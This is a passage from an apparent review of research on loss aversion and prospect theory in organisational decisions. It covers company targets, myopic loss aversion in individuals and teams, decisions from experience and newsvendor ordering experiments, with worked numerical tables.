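Defenders of the prospect theory explanation can measure performance first and risk in later years. This helps with reverse causation, but it doesn't solve the problem created by splitting the sample, because volatile companies are more likely to be far from the target in the first period and will still be volatile in the second. A better test is to follow the same company over time and check whether its returns become more variable after it falls below its own target. The test should also check whether returns become just as variable after a company rises far above its target, which a difference in volatility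 would predict and prospect theory would not.

Researchers can also study decisions, such as acquisitions, divestitures or new products, instead of profits. This avoids the arithmetic problem, because random swings in profit can't create an acquisition. But researchers still have to judge which decisions are risky. Selling a division could be a gamble on the remaining businesses or a way to make the company safer.

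### A company just below its target

Bromiley and Rau's more basic objection is that prospect theory doesn't generally predict the pattern in company records, even if the pattern is real. The usual prediction, caution above the target and risk taking below it, applies when all the possible outcomes fall on one side of the reference point and fairly close to it. Most business projects could leave a company either above or below its target, and loss aversion matters a great deal for those projects.

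The table shows four companies with a target profit of $10 million. Each can follow a safe plan or accept a project that is equally likely to raise or reduce its profit by $4 million. The last column shows how much profit the company would give up to avoid the gamble, calculated from the 1992 estimates.

| Profit under the safe plan ($ million) | Profit with the project ($ million) | Profit it would give up to avoid the gamble ($ million) |
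|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 or 6 | None; it would pay 0.5 to take the gamble |
| 9 | 5 or 13 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 7 or 15 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 14 or 22 | 0.8 |

The company furthest below its target takes the gamble, as the usual account predicts. But the company that expects to miss by only $1 million refuses it. It would refuse even if the better outcome were $15 million instead of $13 million, although the project would then raise its expected profit by $1 million. With these numbers, a company prefers the gamble only if it is at least about $2 million below its target.

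Unlike in the disease problem, the result here depends on the size of λ. At the recent meta-analytic average of 1.955, the company with a safe profit of $9 million still refuses the original gamble, but at 1.31, the lower estimate from mixed gambles, it is almost indifferent. Nobody has a good estimate of λ for a management team.

Bromiley (2009), in *A Prospect Theory Model of Resource Allocation*, reached a similar conclusion from a fuller model in which companies divide resources between projects with both positive and negative payoffs. The results depended mostly on loss aversion and the reference point, and less on the curvature of the value function. Companies near their reference points were the most cautious, more so than companies well above them. In later calculations, Bromiley found that people with typical parameters could be up to ten times as averse to mixed gambles as to gambles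 that offered only gains.

The table is also based on the assumption that managers add a project's result to the company's total profit and compare the sum with the target. Prospect theory gives no particular reason to expect this, because in its standard form people judge each gamble separately. Bromiley and Rau think managers usually do the same, treating a project that loses money as a loss however well the company is doing. If so, all four companies face the same gamble of gaining or losing $4 million. Each would give up about $0.9 million to avoid the gamble, and being below target would make no difference.

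Prospect theory can predict more risk, less risk or no change, so it is hard to test unless researchers specify details such as the reference point and decision weights in advance, which they seldom do. Bromiley and Rau examined 21 of the most cited strategy studies based on the theory and found that only three discussed decision weights. The studies also used very different reference points, including past performance, the average for similar organisations, survival and an executive's own wealth.

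A study of Spanish olive oil mills by Gómez-Mejía and colleagues (2007) shows how much the choice of reference point can matter. They argued that families who own companies care about keeping control as well as about profit. Joining a cooperative could make the business safer, but giving up control could feel like a loss to the family. The family might therefore stay independent to avoid that loss, even though an outsider who looked only at profit would consider the risk unnecessary.

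Targets also change, because managers raise them after success and lower them after failure, according to older theories of how companies behave by March, Herbert Simon and Richard Cyert. A company whose projects all beat its target will raise the target until some of them might miss it. If all its projects fall short, it will lower the target or look for better projects. In both cases the company returns to mixed gambles, which could end above or below the target, and prospect theory predicts caution in such gambles. Long stretches in which every option looks like a loss should therefore be rare outside companies in serious trouble.

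### Bonuses, survival and threat

Managers may have good reasons to gamble when their company is below target, even if they have no unusual attitude to losses. Bromiley and Rau note that companies tend to punish managers much more for missing a target than they reward them for greatly exceeding it. Suppose the managers of the company with a safe profit of $9 million get a bonus only if profit reaches $10 million. They will certainly miss the bonus under the safe plan, while the project gives them an even chance of earning it. A manager who cares only about the bonus will take the gamble that, according to prospect theory, the company should refuse.

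March and Shapira argued that managers' risk taking depends on which of two reference points they are thinking about, a target they hope to reach or a level of performance below which the company might not survive. When the company is below target, a manager who is thinking about the target will take more risk, but one who starts thinking about bankruptcy will become more cautious. Above the target, managers' behaviour depends on whether they are worried about slipping below it or regard failure as a distant possibility. This departs from prospect theory, which has a single reference point.

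Threat rigidity, a theory that Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in 1981, predicts caution for another reason. Under threat, people consider less information, rely on familiar responses and pass control to a few senior managers. An organisation in trouble is then less likely to try anything new. (Staw was thus behind both the best-known theory of why people persist with failing projects and the best-known theory of why threatened organisations freeze. The two are compatible, since continuing an existing project is often the most familiar response available.)

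The accounts make different predictions for the two companies below target in the earlier example.

| Account | Safe profit of $9 million | Safe profit of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, with the target as reference point | Refuses the gamble | Takes the gamble |
| Bonus for reaching the target | Takes the gamble | Has no reason to take it, since neither outcome reaches the target |
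| March and Shapira | Takes the gamble if managers focus on the target | Refuses if managers fear that a loss could end the company |
| Threat rigidity | Little change, if managers see no threat | Refuses if the project is unfamiliar |

Comparing companies above target with those below it isn't enough to distinguish between these accounts. Researchers also need to know how far each company is from its target, whether a project could close the gap and whether failure would threaten the company's survival. A study of Japanese shipbuilders by Pino Audia and Henrich Greve (2006) came closer by taking company size into account. When performance fell below target, small companies became less likely to expand their factories, but large ones did not. A large company can usually survive a bad investment, so the difference fits March and Shapira's account and threat rigidity better than a general rule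 that companies take more risks when they are below target.

Several researchers have tried to combine prospect theory with threat rigidity by asking how managers interpret a problem. Mone, McKinley and Barker (1998) proposed that a company in decline is more likely to innovate if its managers believe they can control the causes. George and colleagues (2006) distinguished between the threat of losing resources and the threat of losing control. Both refinements are reasonable, but they make the theory depend on what managers were thinking, which company records don't show. Bromiley and Rau object that researchers usually infer the frame instead of measuring it. If a researcher decides that managers must have felt threatened because they acted cautiously, no result could count against the theory.

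Measuring the frame is harder still when a management team makes the decision. One director may compare this year's profit with the budget, another with last year's profit and a third with what the bank requires. The team's choice could then depend on whose comparison prevails, and polarisation could make the team bolder or more cautious than any of these reference points implies. Bromiley and Rau therefore think prospect theory is most useful for decisions made by one identifiable person, such as a founder or chief executive. Even then, the reference point may change. A chief executive may aim for the profit that earns a bonus while their job is secure, but care mainly about keeping the job once they expect to be dismissed.

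## Teams that invest over many rounds

A committee that has approved a risky policy can judge it by last month's results or by those of the past three years. In 1995 the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler argued that the length of this period affects how attractive a risk looks. Myopic loss aversion is their term for loss aversion combined with a tendency to judge results over short periods. A favourable gamble shows a loss more often over a month than over a decade, so it looks worse to a loss-averse person who checks it every month.

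Benartzi and Thaler wanted to explain why shares pay so much more than safe assets. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016), in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, put the real return on American shares over the past century at roughly 8% a year, against about 1% for nearly riskless securities. Investors who check their shares often and see many losses may demand a high return for holding them.

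### A bet judged singly or in threes

In 1997 Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea with a task that most later researchers have copied. In each of nine rounds, players receive a new endowment and decide how much of it to stake. They lose the stake with probability 2/3 and win 2.5 times the stake with probability 1/3, so on average they gain a sixth of what they stake. Some players choose a stake every round and see the result immediately. The others choose the same stake for three rounds at a time and then see the combined result.

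The table shows the possible results of three rounds for each unit staked per round.

| Wins | Probability | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/27 | +7.5 |
| 2 | 6/27 | +4 |
| 1 | 12/27 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 8/27 | −3 |

If value is linear apart from loss aversion (λ) and people take probabilities at face value, a single round is worth (2.5 − 2λ)/3, which is positive if λ is below 1.25. Three rounds together are worth (37.5 − 24λ)/27, which is positive if λ is below about 1.56. The chance of a loss falls from 67% for one round to 30% for three, because one win more than covers two losses.

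Only someone with a λ between 1.25 and 1.56 would refuse the bet when judging one round at a time but accept it when judging three together. A player with the 1992 estimate of 2.25, or the recent meta-analytic average of 1.955, would refuse it in both cases. With a λ of 2.25, a player would have to judge ten rounds together before the bet looked worthwhile, and the experiment has only nine. Including the 1992 estimates of curvature and decision weights raises the limits only to about 1.33 and 1.66. In *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024) assume a λ of 1.6 in their calculations and acknowledge that a player with a λ of 2.25 would refuse both versions.

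The linear account also predicts that people will stake everything or nothing, because doubling the stake doubles both the possible gain and the possible loss. But in an experiment that Sutter (2008) describes in *Individual behavior and group membership*, about 70% of individuals' choices were in between. The linear account can explain why a longer period makes the bet more attractive, but not the amounts people stake.

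### Students and professional traders

In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (working paper 2002, journal version 2005), Haigh and List gave the task to 64 students and 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade. They expected the professionals to show a much weaker effect. The table gives the average stake as a percentage of the endowment, with Gneezy and Potters's original result for comparison.

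| Participants | Results every round | Results every three rounds | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch students, 1997 | 50.5 | 67.4 | 16.9 |
| American students | 50.9 | 62.5 | 11.6 |
| Chicago traders | 45 | 75 | 30 |

The traders showed a larger effect than the students, mainly because they staked more than the students when they saw results every three rounds. When they saw results every round, they staked slightly less than the students, but the difference was not statistically significant. Working in a market evidently had not removed the effect, although the sample was small and included clerks and other exchange employees as well as active traders.

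The original bet is unlike most investments, since players either lose their whole stake or win 2.5 times as much. In 2017 Beshears and colleagues tried more realistic returns and found no clear effect, which suggested that the effect depended on the artificial bet. Schwaiger and colleagues then tested 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. Separately and together, they changed the possible returns to +25% and −10%, let returns compound and added more rounds. The effect appeared in every condition, though it was smaller in some of the more realistic ones. Earlier studies may have had too few people to detect it.

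The effect is therefore fairly well established, but its explanation remains unsettled. *Some (Mis)facts about Myopic Loss Aversion* (Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Ponti and Tomás, 2015) shows that expected utility theory can produce the same result without loss aversion. In its model, players add gains and losses to the endowment, so losing a stake only reduces their overall gain from taking part. A player with risk aversion in the middle of the paper's estimates would stake about 44% of the endowment when choosing for one round and 85% when choosing for three, because three independent bets spread the risk.

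These players aren't loss averse, but they are still short-sighted. They consider only the current round or block and ignore later rounds and any money they already have. If they counted even two extra endowments as part of their wealth, they would stake everything in both conditions.

When Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues fitted a linear model with loss aversion to data from 249 people, they estimated λ at 1.27 to 1.29, just inside the range that the simple account requires. When they also allowed for curvature, the estimate fell to 1, meaning no loss aversion. The task provides stronger evidence that people judge bets over short periods than that they weigh losses more heavily than gains. A team that stakes more than individuals do may therefore be less short-sighted or less cautious without being less loss averse.

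### Whether teams reduce the effect or just stake more

Sutter (2007), in *Are teams prone to myopic loss aversion?*, compared individuals with teams of three in this task. According to Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zeileis (2013), in *No myopic loss aversion in adolescents?*, the teams also showed myopic loss aversion, but less strongly, and they staked more than individuals. When results came every round, 64 individuals staked an average of 39.4% of their endowment and 28 teams staked 55.7%.

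Teams had less room to increase their stakes, so the weaker effect doesn't necessarily mean that they were less short-sighted. In the 1997 experiment, seeing results every three rounds closed about a third of the gap between the average stake and the maximum. If the same had happened here, the average stake would have risen from 39% to 60% for individuals and from 56% to 71% for teams. The effect would have been 21 points for individuals and 15 for teams, even though both had closed the same share of the gap.

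The samples were also too small to measure such a difference well. If average stakes had a standard deviation of 25 points and the three-round condition had as many individuals and teams as the other condition, the difference between the two effects would have a margin of error of about 16 points, nearly as large as the original effect. To detect that teams halve a 17-point effect, a study would need about 540 teams of three and 540 individuals, nearly as many people as Schwaiger and colleagues tested.

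Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 755 Austrian pupils aged 11 to 18, some deciding alone and others in pairs. Neither individuals nor pairs staked significantly more when results came every three rounds. But pairs staked more than individuals in both conditions, on average by about 6 points among younger pupils and 19 among older ones. The researchers suspect that earlier studies found the effect partly because their participants had chosen to take part, whereas almost every pupil in these classes took part. This explanation needs testing, since Schwaiger and colleagues found the effect repeatedly among students. The experiment can't show whether pairs reduce the effect, because individuals didn't show it, but it supports the finding that teams stake more.

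### Why teams stake more

Discussion could lead teams to stake more than individuals, because someone may point out that the bet is favourable on average. In the 2008 paper, Sutter tested whether shared earnings could also raise the stakes. In groups of three strangers, each member chose the stake alone for three of the nine rounds, and all three earned the same amount from it. Without communication, they staked 50.3%, clearly more than people who decided only for themselves and not significantly less than teams. When members could send each other written suggestions, the figure rose to 61.4%.

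One person made each of these choices, so shared blame can't explain the higher stakes. Members may have wanted to earn more for the others. The most common message was to stake a lot because high stakes gave the highest expected earnings. In another version, students decided alone, then in teams, then alone again. They staked 45% before the team rounds, 54% during them and 51% afterwards, so some of the increase lasted.

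Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2013), in *Risk-taking in social settings*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of sharing the payoff. They repeated Sutter's comparison of groups and individuals, using students in Nottingham, and again found that groups staked more. In two further conditions, with 83 groups of three, members discussed the bet by online chat but chose their own stakes and kept their own earnings. They staked no more on average than people who never talked, though members of the same group chose more similar amounts.

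Together, the two studies suggest that shared earnings matter more than discussion. If so, a board is more likely to behave like Sutter's teams when its directors share responsibility for one result than when each defends a separate budget.

Viscusi, Phillips and Kroll (2011), in *Risky Investment Decisions*, found that people may influence one another without talking. They asked 144 students how much to spend on an imaginary lawsuit, where spending more improved the chance of winning but eventually cost more than it was worth. Students in groups of six could see the amounts the others proposed, and this changed their own proposals even when their payoff depended only on their own choice. When the group's median proposal decided the spending, low proposals tended to rise and high ones to fall.

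### Groups choosing between lotteries

Experiments with lotteries don't support the idea that groups are generally bolder than individuals, as the investment results might suggest. *How groups reach agreement in risky choices* (Zhang and Casari, 2009) reviews three studies in which groups of three were more cautious than individuals and one that found no difference. Viscusi and colleagues cite one of the three, by Shupp and Williams, as finding that groups were more cautious when the risk was high and bolder when it was low. That pattern doesn't easily explain why Sutter's teams staked more than individuals on a bet that loses two times out of three.

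In Zhang and Casari's own experiment, 120 students chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a chance of winning 150, which rose from zero to 70% over 15 choices. In the first seven choices, where the risky option had the lower average payoff, individuals took it 2% of the time and groups 0.4%. From the eighth choice onwards, where it had the higher average payoff, individuals took it 57.4% of the time and groups 61.7%. Groups' choices were therefore closer to those of someone who cares only about the average payoff.

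The groups had to agree unanimously or earn nothing. When members disagreed, the minority prevailed 19% of the time, and was more likely to if it favoured the option with the higher average payoff. This fits the messages about expected earnings in Sutter's experiment, because the Gneezy and Potters bet always has a positive average return. A team may stake more because someone makes that argument, rather than because its members like risk. Practice may account for about a third of the change in the lottery experiment, however, because members' proposals had already moved from 57.4% to 58.8% before any discussion.

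How players are paid may also explain some of the difference between investment and lottery experiments. Players in the investment task keep their earnings from all nine rounds, so wins can make up for losses. In the lottery experiments that Zhang and Casari review, the researchers paid for only one randomly chosen decision. A team that thought about its total earnings would have good reason to take more risk in the investment task but not in the lotteries. Some of Sutter's participants argued that they could expect to win about three of the nine rounds, but those who received this message did not stake noticeably more.

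### Chasing losses

In their conference paper *Myopic Loss Aversion In Groups*, Feldman and Lee (2025) report that groups can intensify myopic loss aversion, but they define it as a tendency to "chase losses", or take risks to recover money already lost. Gneezy and Potters studied a different behaviour, in which people take less risk when they make decisions and see results more often. A team could show both behaviours by staking little on average but more after each loss.

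Feldman and Lee compared players' unsettled (paper) losses with their settled (realised) losses. Prospect theory suggests the difference could matter because settling a loss may move a player's reference point down to the new balance, much as writing off the money spent on a failing project does for a manager.

Feldman (2024) registered the experiment under the same title. The plan was for about 170 people to play four rounds alone, then four rounds in 85 pairs who had to agree on a stake. Feldman predicted that the bias would appear in both settings but did not say where it would be stronger. Because everyone played alone first and nobody played all eight rounds alone, the pairs' behaviour could also reflect practice or earlier losses.

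Feldman and Lee used a language model to help analyse the conversations. They attribute the stronger bias to quick agreement, shared emotion and a shift towards risk. These are plausible causes, but pairs who already wanted to recover their money would also agree quickly.

The Austrian pupils' choices provide some independent support. Allowing for the number of previous wins, individuals staked about 7 points more after a loss than after a win, and pairs about 20 points more. Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win makes another win less likely. Loss chasing could also explain it, since it too predicts higher stakes after a loss. Asking players to estimate their chance of winning the next round would help to separate the two explanations.

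### How often a committee reviews results

The review schedule can act as a frame because it determines which results a committee adds together before judging them. The table covers a programme that each month has a 55% chance of gaining $1 million and a 45% chance of losing $1 million. It uses linear value, as in the first calculation, and assumes that monthly results are independent.

| Period judged | Chance of a loss over the period (%) | Programme looks worthwhile if λ is below |
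|---|---|---|
| One month | 45 | 1.22 |
| Three months | 43 | 1.49 |
| One year | 26 | 2.44 |

With λ at 1.955, someone would reject the programme when judging it monthly or quarterly but accept it when judging it annually, even though the programme and its description are the same.

A yes-or-no vote could magnify the effect. Suppose that 40% of potential directors would approve the programme after a quarterly review and 65% after an annual one. Under majority rule, 32% of five-person boards would approve it after a quarterly review and 76% after an annual one, so a 25-point difference between individuals would become a 45-point difference between boards. Sutter's teams could compromise on an amount, but a board that must approve or reject a proposal can't, so the weaker effect in those teams may not apply to such a board.

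Gneezy and Potters changed how often players saw results and how often they could change their stake at the same time. For a committee, these correspond to how often it receives reports and when it votes. Fellner and Sutter (2008), in *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion*, found that the two contributed almost equally to the effect. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, varied them separately in two larger studies and found that the effect came mainly from how often people could revise their decisions.

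Larson and colleagues' experiment with professional currency traders is hard to reconcile with the 2025 studies. Some traders saw prices every second and others every four hours, but all could trade whenever they liked. Those who saw prices less often invested 33% more in a risky fund and made 53% more profit. The higher profit is weak evidence about ordinary markets, because the researchers had designed the fund to rise. As for the difference in investment, new prices may have prompted traders to reconsider, so those who saw fewer may have made fewer decisions in practice.

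A committee that is too cautious about a favourable programme should probably start by voting on it less often, while still receiving regular figures. It could also ask for results since the start of the programme as well as the latest month's. Members may not choose such a schedule themselves, since Fellner and Sutter found that people preferred frequent results and short commitments. Making a longer commitment or less frequent results the default led them to invest more.

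This advice applies only if the programme is worth continuing. Players in the experiments know the odds, so they learn nothing new about the bet from a loss. In a company, a bad month may be the first sign that the original forecast was wrong, and a committee that votes once a year could then keep funding a failing project for months. The committee can reduce that risk by agreeing in advance which results would trigger an early review, such as a cumulative loss above a set amount, and by asking someone outside the project to watch for them.

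## Choices learned from repeated feedback

People who answer the disease problem know the odds but never find out how many lives their programme saved. A purchasing manager may start without knowing the odds and learn them from years of results. Researchers have studied both situations and a third in between, and findings from one don't always apply to the others.

| Situation | Knows the odds beforehand | Sees results | Example |
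|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Yes | No | Tversky and Kahneman's students, who valued gambles over three sessions |
| Repeated play with known odds | Yes | Yes | Gneezy and Potters's nine-round investment task |
| Decisions from experience | No | Yes | Pressing unmarked buttons to find out what they pay |

Answering the same question repeatedly without seeing results can make people more consistent, but they can't learn from it that they chose badly. They can learn this from results, although someone who learns the odds only from results may never see an unlikely outcome.

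### Odds read and odds experienced

In one of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, 20% of people chose an 80% chance of a prize over a sure amount three quarters as large. In 2003 Greg Barron and Ido Erev turned the problem into two unmarked buttons, which people pressed repeatedly, seeing the payoff each time. They chose the risky option 63% of the time.

Either the repetition or the way people learned the odds could explain the change. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They let 50 students press the buttons for free until they felt ready, then make a single choice for money. Another 50 read a description of the same options. Twenty-five students from each group received each problem. The table shows the four problems that had a sure option.

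| Risky option | Sure option | Chose risky option, description (%) | Chose risky option, experience (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36 | 88 |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48 | 20 |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72 | 44 |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36 | 72 |

In the first problem, the 1992 value function makes winning 3 worth 78% as much as winning 4, so the risky option is better only if the 80% chance gets a decision weight above 0.78. The 1992 weighting function gives it 0.61, because people who read the odds give too much weight to the 20% chance of nothing. The students who read the description mostly chose as the theory predicts. Those who had pressed the buttons chose as if the 20% chance hardly mattered. (The second problem fits the theory less well. The 1992 estimates imply that most people who read the description should take the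 long shot, but only 48% did.)

Small samples explain much of the difference. The typical student pressed each button about seven times. Someone who draws seven times from the first risky option has a 58% chance of seeing the zero at most once, and the draws then average more than the sure 3. In the second problem, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32. If everyone had drawn exactly seven times, only about 12 would be expected to miss it, so chance may have made the gap in this experiment unusually large.

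Later evidence supports that suspicion. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices based on description differed from those based on experience by 10 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points, compared with an average of 36 in the four problems above. When both options were risky, the gap was much smaller, and on one measure it nearly disappeared.

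Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error alone explained the gap. If people never see an outcome, ignoring it doesn't show how they weigh probabilities. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) takes up this objection. Wulff and colleagues agree that sampling error is the largest cause. When people decided for themselves when to stop, they had missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. But when the researchers looked only at people whose samples closely matched the true odds, the gap remained in five of six problems. So experience probably does lead people to give rare events less weight, though not by as much as the 2004 results suggest.

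The gap matters more for a proposal with a small chance of disaster than for the disease problem. The one-third and two-thirds chances in the disease problem aren't rare, so we can infer little from the gap about how people would respond to it after experience. Suppose five directors have each overseen seven projects, and each project had a one-in-20 chance of failing catastrophically. Any one director has a 70% chance of never having seen such a failure. If they oversaw different projects, there is only a 17% chance that none of them has seen one. But there is an 83% chance that at least three haven't, so a majority vote based on personal experience would usually ignore the risk.

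Discussion could help if the director who saw the failure describes it, but groups tend to talk about information their members already share. If all five directors oversaw the same seven projects, they have no extra experience to pool, and the chance that none of them has seen a failure is still 70%.

### Loss aversion over small repeated stakes

Richard Thaler and colleagues found in 1997 that people learning from results put about 60% of their money into a safe bond, although a riskier stock paid four times as much on average. When the researchers raised every payoff so that nobody could lose, people invested more in the stock, which looked like evidence of loss aversion.

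Erev, Ert and Yechiam (2008) proposed a different explanation in *Loss Aversion, Diminishing Sensitivity, and the Effect of Experience on Repeated Decisions*. If the value function flattens quickly, a large gain feels only slightly better than a small one, so a safe option that always pays something is attractive even to someone who isn't loss averse.

Erev and colleagues tested for loss aversion by having 45 students choose between two buttons 100 times for each of several problems. In one problem, the first button always gave 0 points and the second was equally likely to win or lose 1,000. A loss-averse person should avoid the second button, but the students chose the first only 51% of the time. When every payoff rose by 1,000, so that losses were impossible, they chose the first button 70% of the time, whereas loss aversion predicts a decrease. Erev and colleagues also cite a 1964 study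 by Katz in which people, over 400 rounds, were indifferent between a gamble to win or lose 1 and a gamble to win or lose 4.

The stakes were tiny, since losing 1,000 points cost a student about two US cents, and Erev and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to bigger decisions. They don't dispute loss aversion in single choices between described gambles, but they suggest that it may partly be a forecasting error, in which people expect losses to affect them more than they do. A board reading about a possible loss also has to forecast how that loss would affect it.

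Evidence from larger hypothetical stakes is also hard to interpret. Ert and Erev cite a problem in which only 45% of people accepted an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. With the 1992 curvature and decision weights, refusing would require a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above about 3.1, far higher than the usual averages. Something besides loss aversion presumably led people to refuse, perhaps being asked to accept or reject a gamble instead of choosing between two options.

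Another experiment by Erev and colleagues tested whether feedback removes an effect of how choices are described. They gave 100 students the same problems with the same monetary stakes, but half saw payoffs of a few points and half saw payoffs 100 times larger, with each point worth a hundredth as much. Students who saw large numbers chose the safer option about 10 percentage points more often when the risky one could lose than when it couldn't, whereas those who saw small numbers chose it about 5 percentage points less often. The difference between the two groups grew slightly over 100 rounds.

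Feedback therefore did not correct an effect caused entirely by the units. That isn't very surprising, because each student saw only one set of units and nothing in the results suggested the other. Similarly, a division that always receives its results as shortfalls from budget may never learn how it would have acted on the same results reported as profits.

### Experienced traders

In 2003 and 2004 the economist John List published experiments on people with far more practice. At sports-card shows, List gave dealers and ordinary visitors one of two objects of similar value, chosen at random, then offered to swap it for the other. Because the objects were assigned randomly, about half the people should have wanted to swap. Visitors with little trading experience mostly kept what they had, as loss aversion predicts if giving up an object counts as a loss. Dealers and experienced collectors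 swapped much more often. The 2004 study used mugs and chocolate bars, which card dealers don't normally trade, so expert knowledge of the goods can't explain the result.

People who dislike giving things up may avoid becoming dealers, or soon stop, in which case experience would not have made anyone more willing to trade. List addressed this objection in a 2011 experiment that assigned extra trading experience at random, and again found that experience reduced the reluctance to trade.

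Experience in a market may change the reference point without changing loss aversion. A dealer who acquires a card in order to sell it has no reason to treat the sale as a loss. This could also explain why, in Haigh and List's experiment, Chicago traders were no less sensitive than students to how often they saw results. Traders buy positions for profit, so they still see a fall in price as a loss, however many positions they have sold before.

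Kellen Mrkva and colleagues gave a broader reply in 2020, based on five samples totalling more than 17,000 people. Loss aversion was weaker among people with more education and more knowledge of the subject, and stronger among older people, but it did not generally disappear. These results and the button experiments suggest that loss aversion depends on the person, the stakes and how familiar the decision is. A company's buyers, who make hundreds of small decisions a year, may therefore treat losses differently from its board when the board is considering a single large acquisition.

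### How much stock to order

In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold units are wasted, and running out means losing sales. Companies face the same problem with fashion, computers and special promotions.

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, gave the newsvendor problem to MBA students at Duke University. Each unit sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency, and unsold units were worth nothing. The students knew that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

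One product cost 3 francs. An extra unit earned 9 francs if it sold and lost 3 if it didn't, so it was worth ordering if it had at least a 25% chance of selling. The 225th unit had about that chance, so the most profitable order was 225. The other product cost 9 francs, so an extra unit earned 3 or lost 9 and needed a 75% chance of selling, which made 75 the most profitable order.

The 33 students with usable data ordered an average of 177 units of the high-margin product and 134 of the low-margin one. Each figure lies between the best order for that product and the average demand of 150, a pattern called the pull-to-centre effect. It cost the students about 5% of their expected profit on the high-margin product and 61% on the low-margin one. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, which covers 24 papers, finds the effect very stable, although its relative size for the two kinds of product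 depends on the design of the experiment.

The averages hide large differences between people. *Modeling newsvendor behavior* (Uppari and Hasija, 2019) cites a reanalysis of four experiments in which 28% to 45% of participants had average orders outside the range between mean demand and the best order.

### Zero profit or average demand as the reference point

If the reference point is zero profit, as seems natural, a loss-averse seller would order less of both products, because a smaller order reduces the possible loss. People do order too little of the high-margin product, but they order too much of the low-margin one.

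The table compares the predictions with the students' orders. It uses linear value and a λ of 1.955, the recent meta-analytic average.

| | High-margin product | Low-margin product |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable order | 225 | 75 |
| Loss-averse order, compared with zero profit | 212 | 49 |
| Loss-averse order, compared with the profit from ordering 150 | 187 | 113 |
| Average order in the experiment | 177 | 134 |

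In the full theory, the value function flattens as losses grow, which encourages risk taking over losses and could increase some orders. Schweitzer and Cachon therefore ran a second experiment in which nobody could lose. They raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that even the worst combination of order and demand earned 12 francs. With only gains possible, prospect theory predicts caution and orders below the optimum for both products. The students ordered 1,093 of the high-margin product, below the optimum of 1,125, but 1,022 of the low-margin one, above the optimum of 975.

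In *Prospect Theory and the Newsvendor Problem*, Nagarajan and Shechter (2014) concluded that prospect theory can't explain the usual pattern of orders. Uppari and Hasija note that their analysis allowed for decision weights. In *A Note on "Prospect Theory and the Newsvendor Problem"*, Zhao and Geng object that the analysis covered only a special case of the theory.

Prospect theory's prediction depends on the reference point. Long and Nasiry (2015), in *Prospect Theory Explains Newsvendor Behavior*, assumed that people compare their profit with a weighted average of the highest and lowest profits their order could produce. This assumption yields the pull-to-centre effect, but Uppari and Hasija call the choice of reference point arbitrary. They compared it with several others, including the highest payoff, the lowest payoff and average demand. The model using average demand fitted best, with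 up to 31% less prediction error than the other models.

The third row of the table shows why average demand works as a reference point. If sellers compare each result with what they would have earned by ordering 150, any other order will do better at some levels of demand and worse at others. A loss-averse seller gives more weight to the cases where it does worse, so both orders move towards 150.

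Uppari and Hasija compared candidate reference points, which is more convincing than picking one because it fits, but they still chose among the candidates using orders that were already known. They acknowledge that there are infinitely many possible reference points, so the theory is as hard to test here as with company targets.

Schweitzer and Cachon proposed a simpler explanation, in which people start from the average demand of 150 and adjust too little. Researchers could test between the two explanations by first measuring each person's loss aversion in another task. The reference-point account predicts that more loss-averse people will order closer to 150, while the adjustment account gives no reason to expect this.

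### Why results correct orders so slowly

The students made 15 decisions about each product and saw demand and profit after each one, but their average orders did not change significantly over the rounds. In 64% of cases they repeated their previous order. When they did change it, they were more than twice as likely to move towards the latest demand as away from it. *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect* builds a learning model around the same tendency to rely on recent demand. Training did not correct the students' behaviour either, since everyone in the second experiment had studied the ordering problem on a course the year before.

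The results themselves partly explain this. For the low-margin product, an order of 134 earns more than the optimal 75 whenever demand is at least 120, which happens in 60% of rounds. The larger order is worse on average only because it earns so much less in the other 40%. Someone comparing the two orders over 15 rounds would have roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing the worse one earn more. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 55 rounds.

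Much faster feedback seems to improve ordering decisions. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (2025), Cary Deck and colleagues let people set an order and watch the results arrive every few seconds. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* reports that participants saw hundreds of outcomes instead of a few dozen. The pull-to-centre effect shrank greatly and may have disappeared, and some of the improvement carried over to the slower version of the task. Seeing many results for the same order helped more than being able to try many different orders.

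A shop that orders weekly would need about a year to see 55 results, and a fashion company with four seasons a year would need nearly 14 years, during which its products and customers would change. A simulation based on past demand could show buyers that many results in an afternoon.

### Teams that order stock

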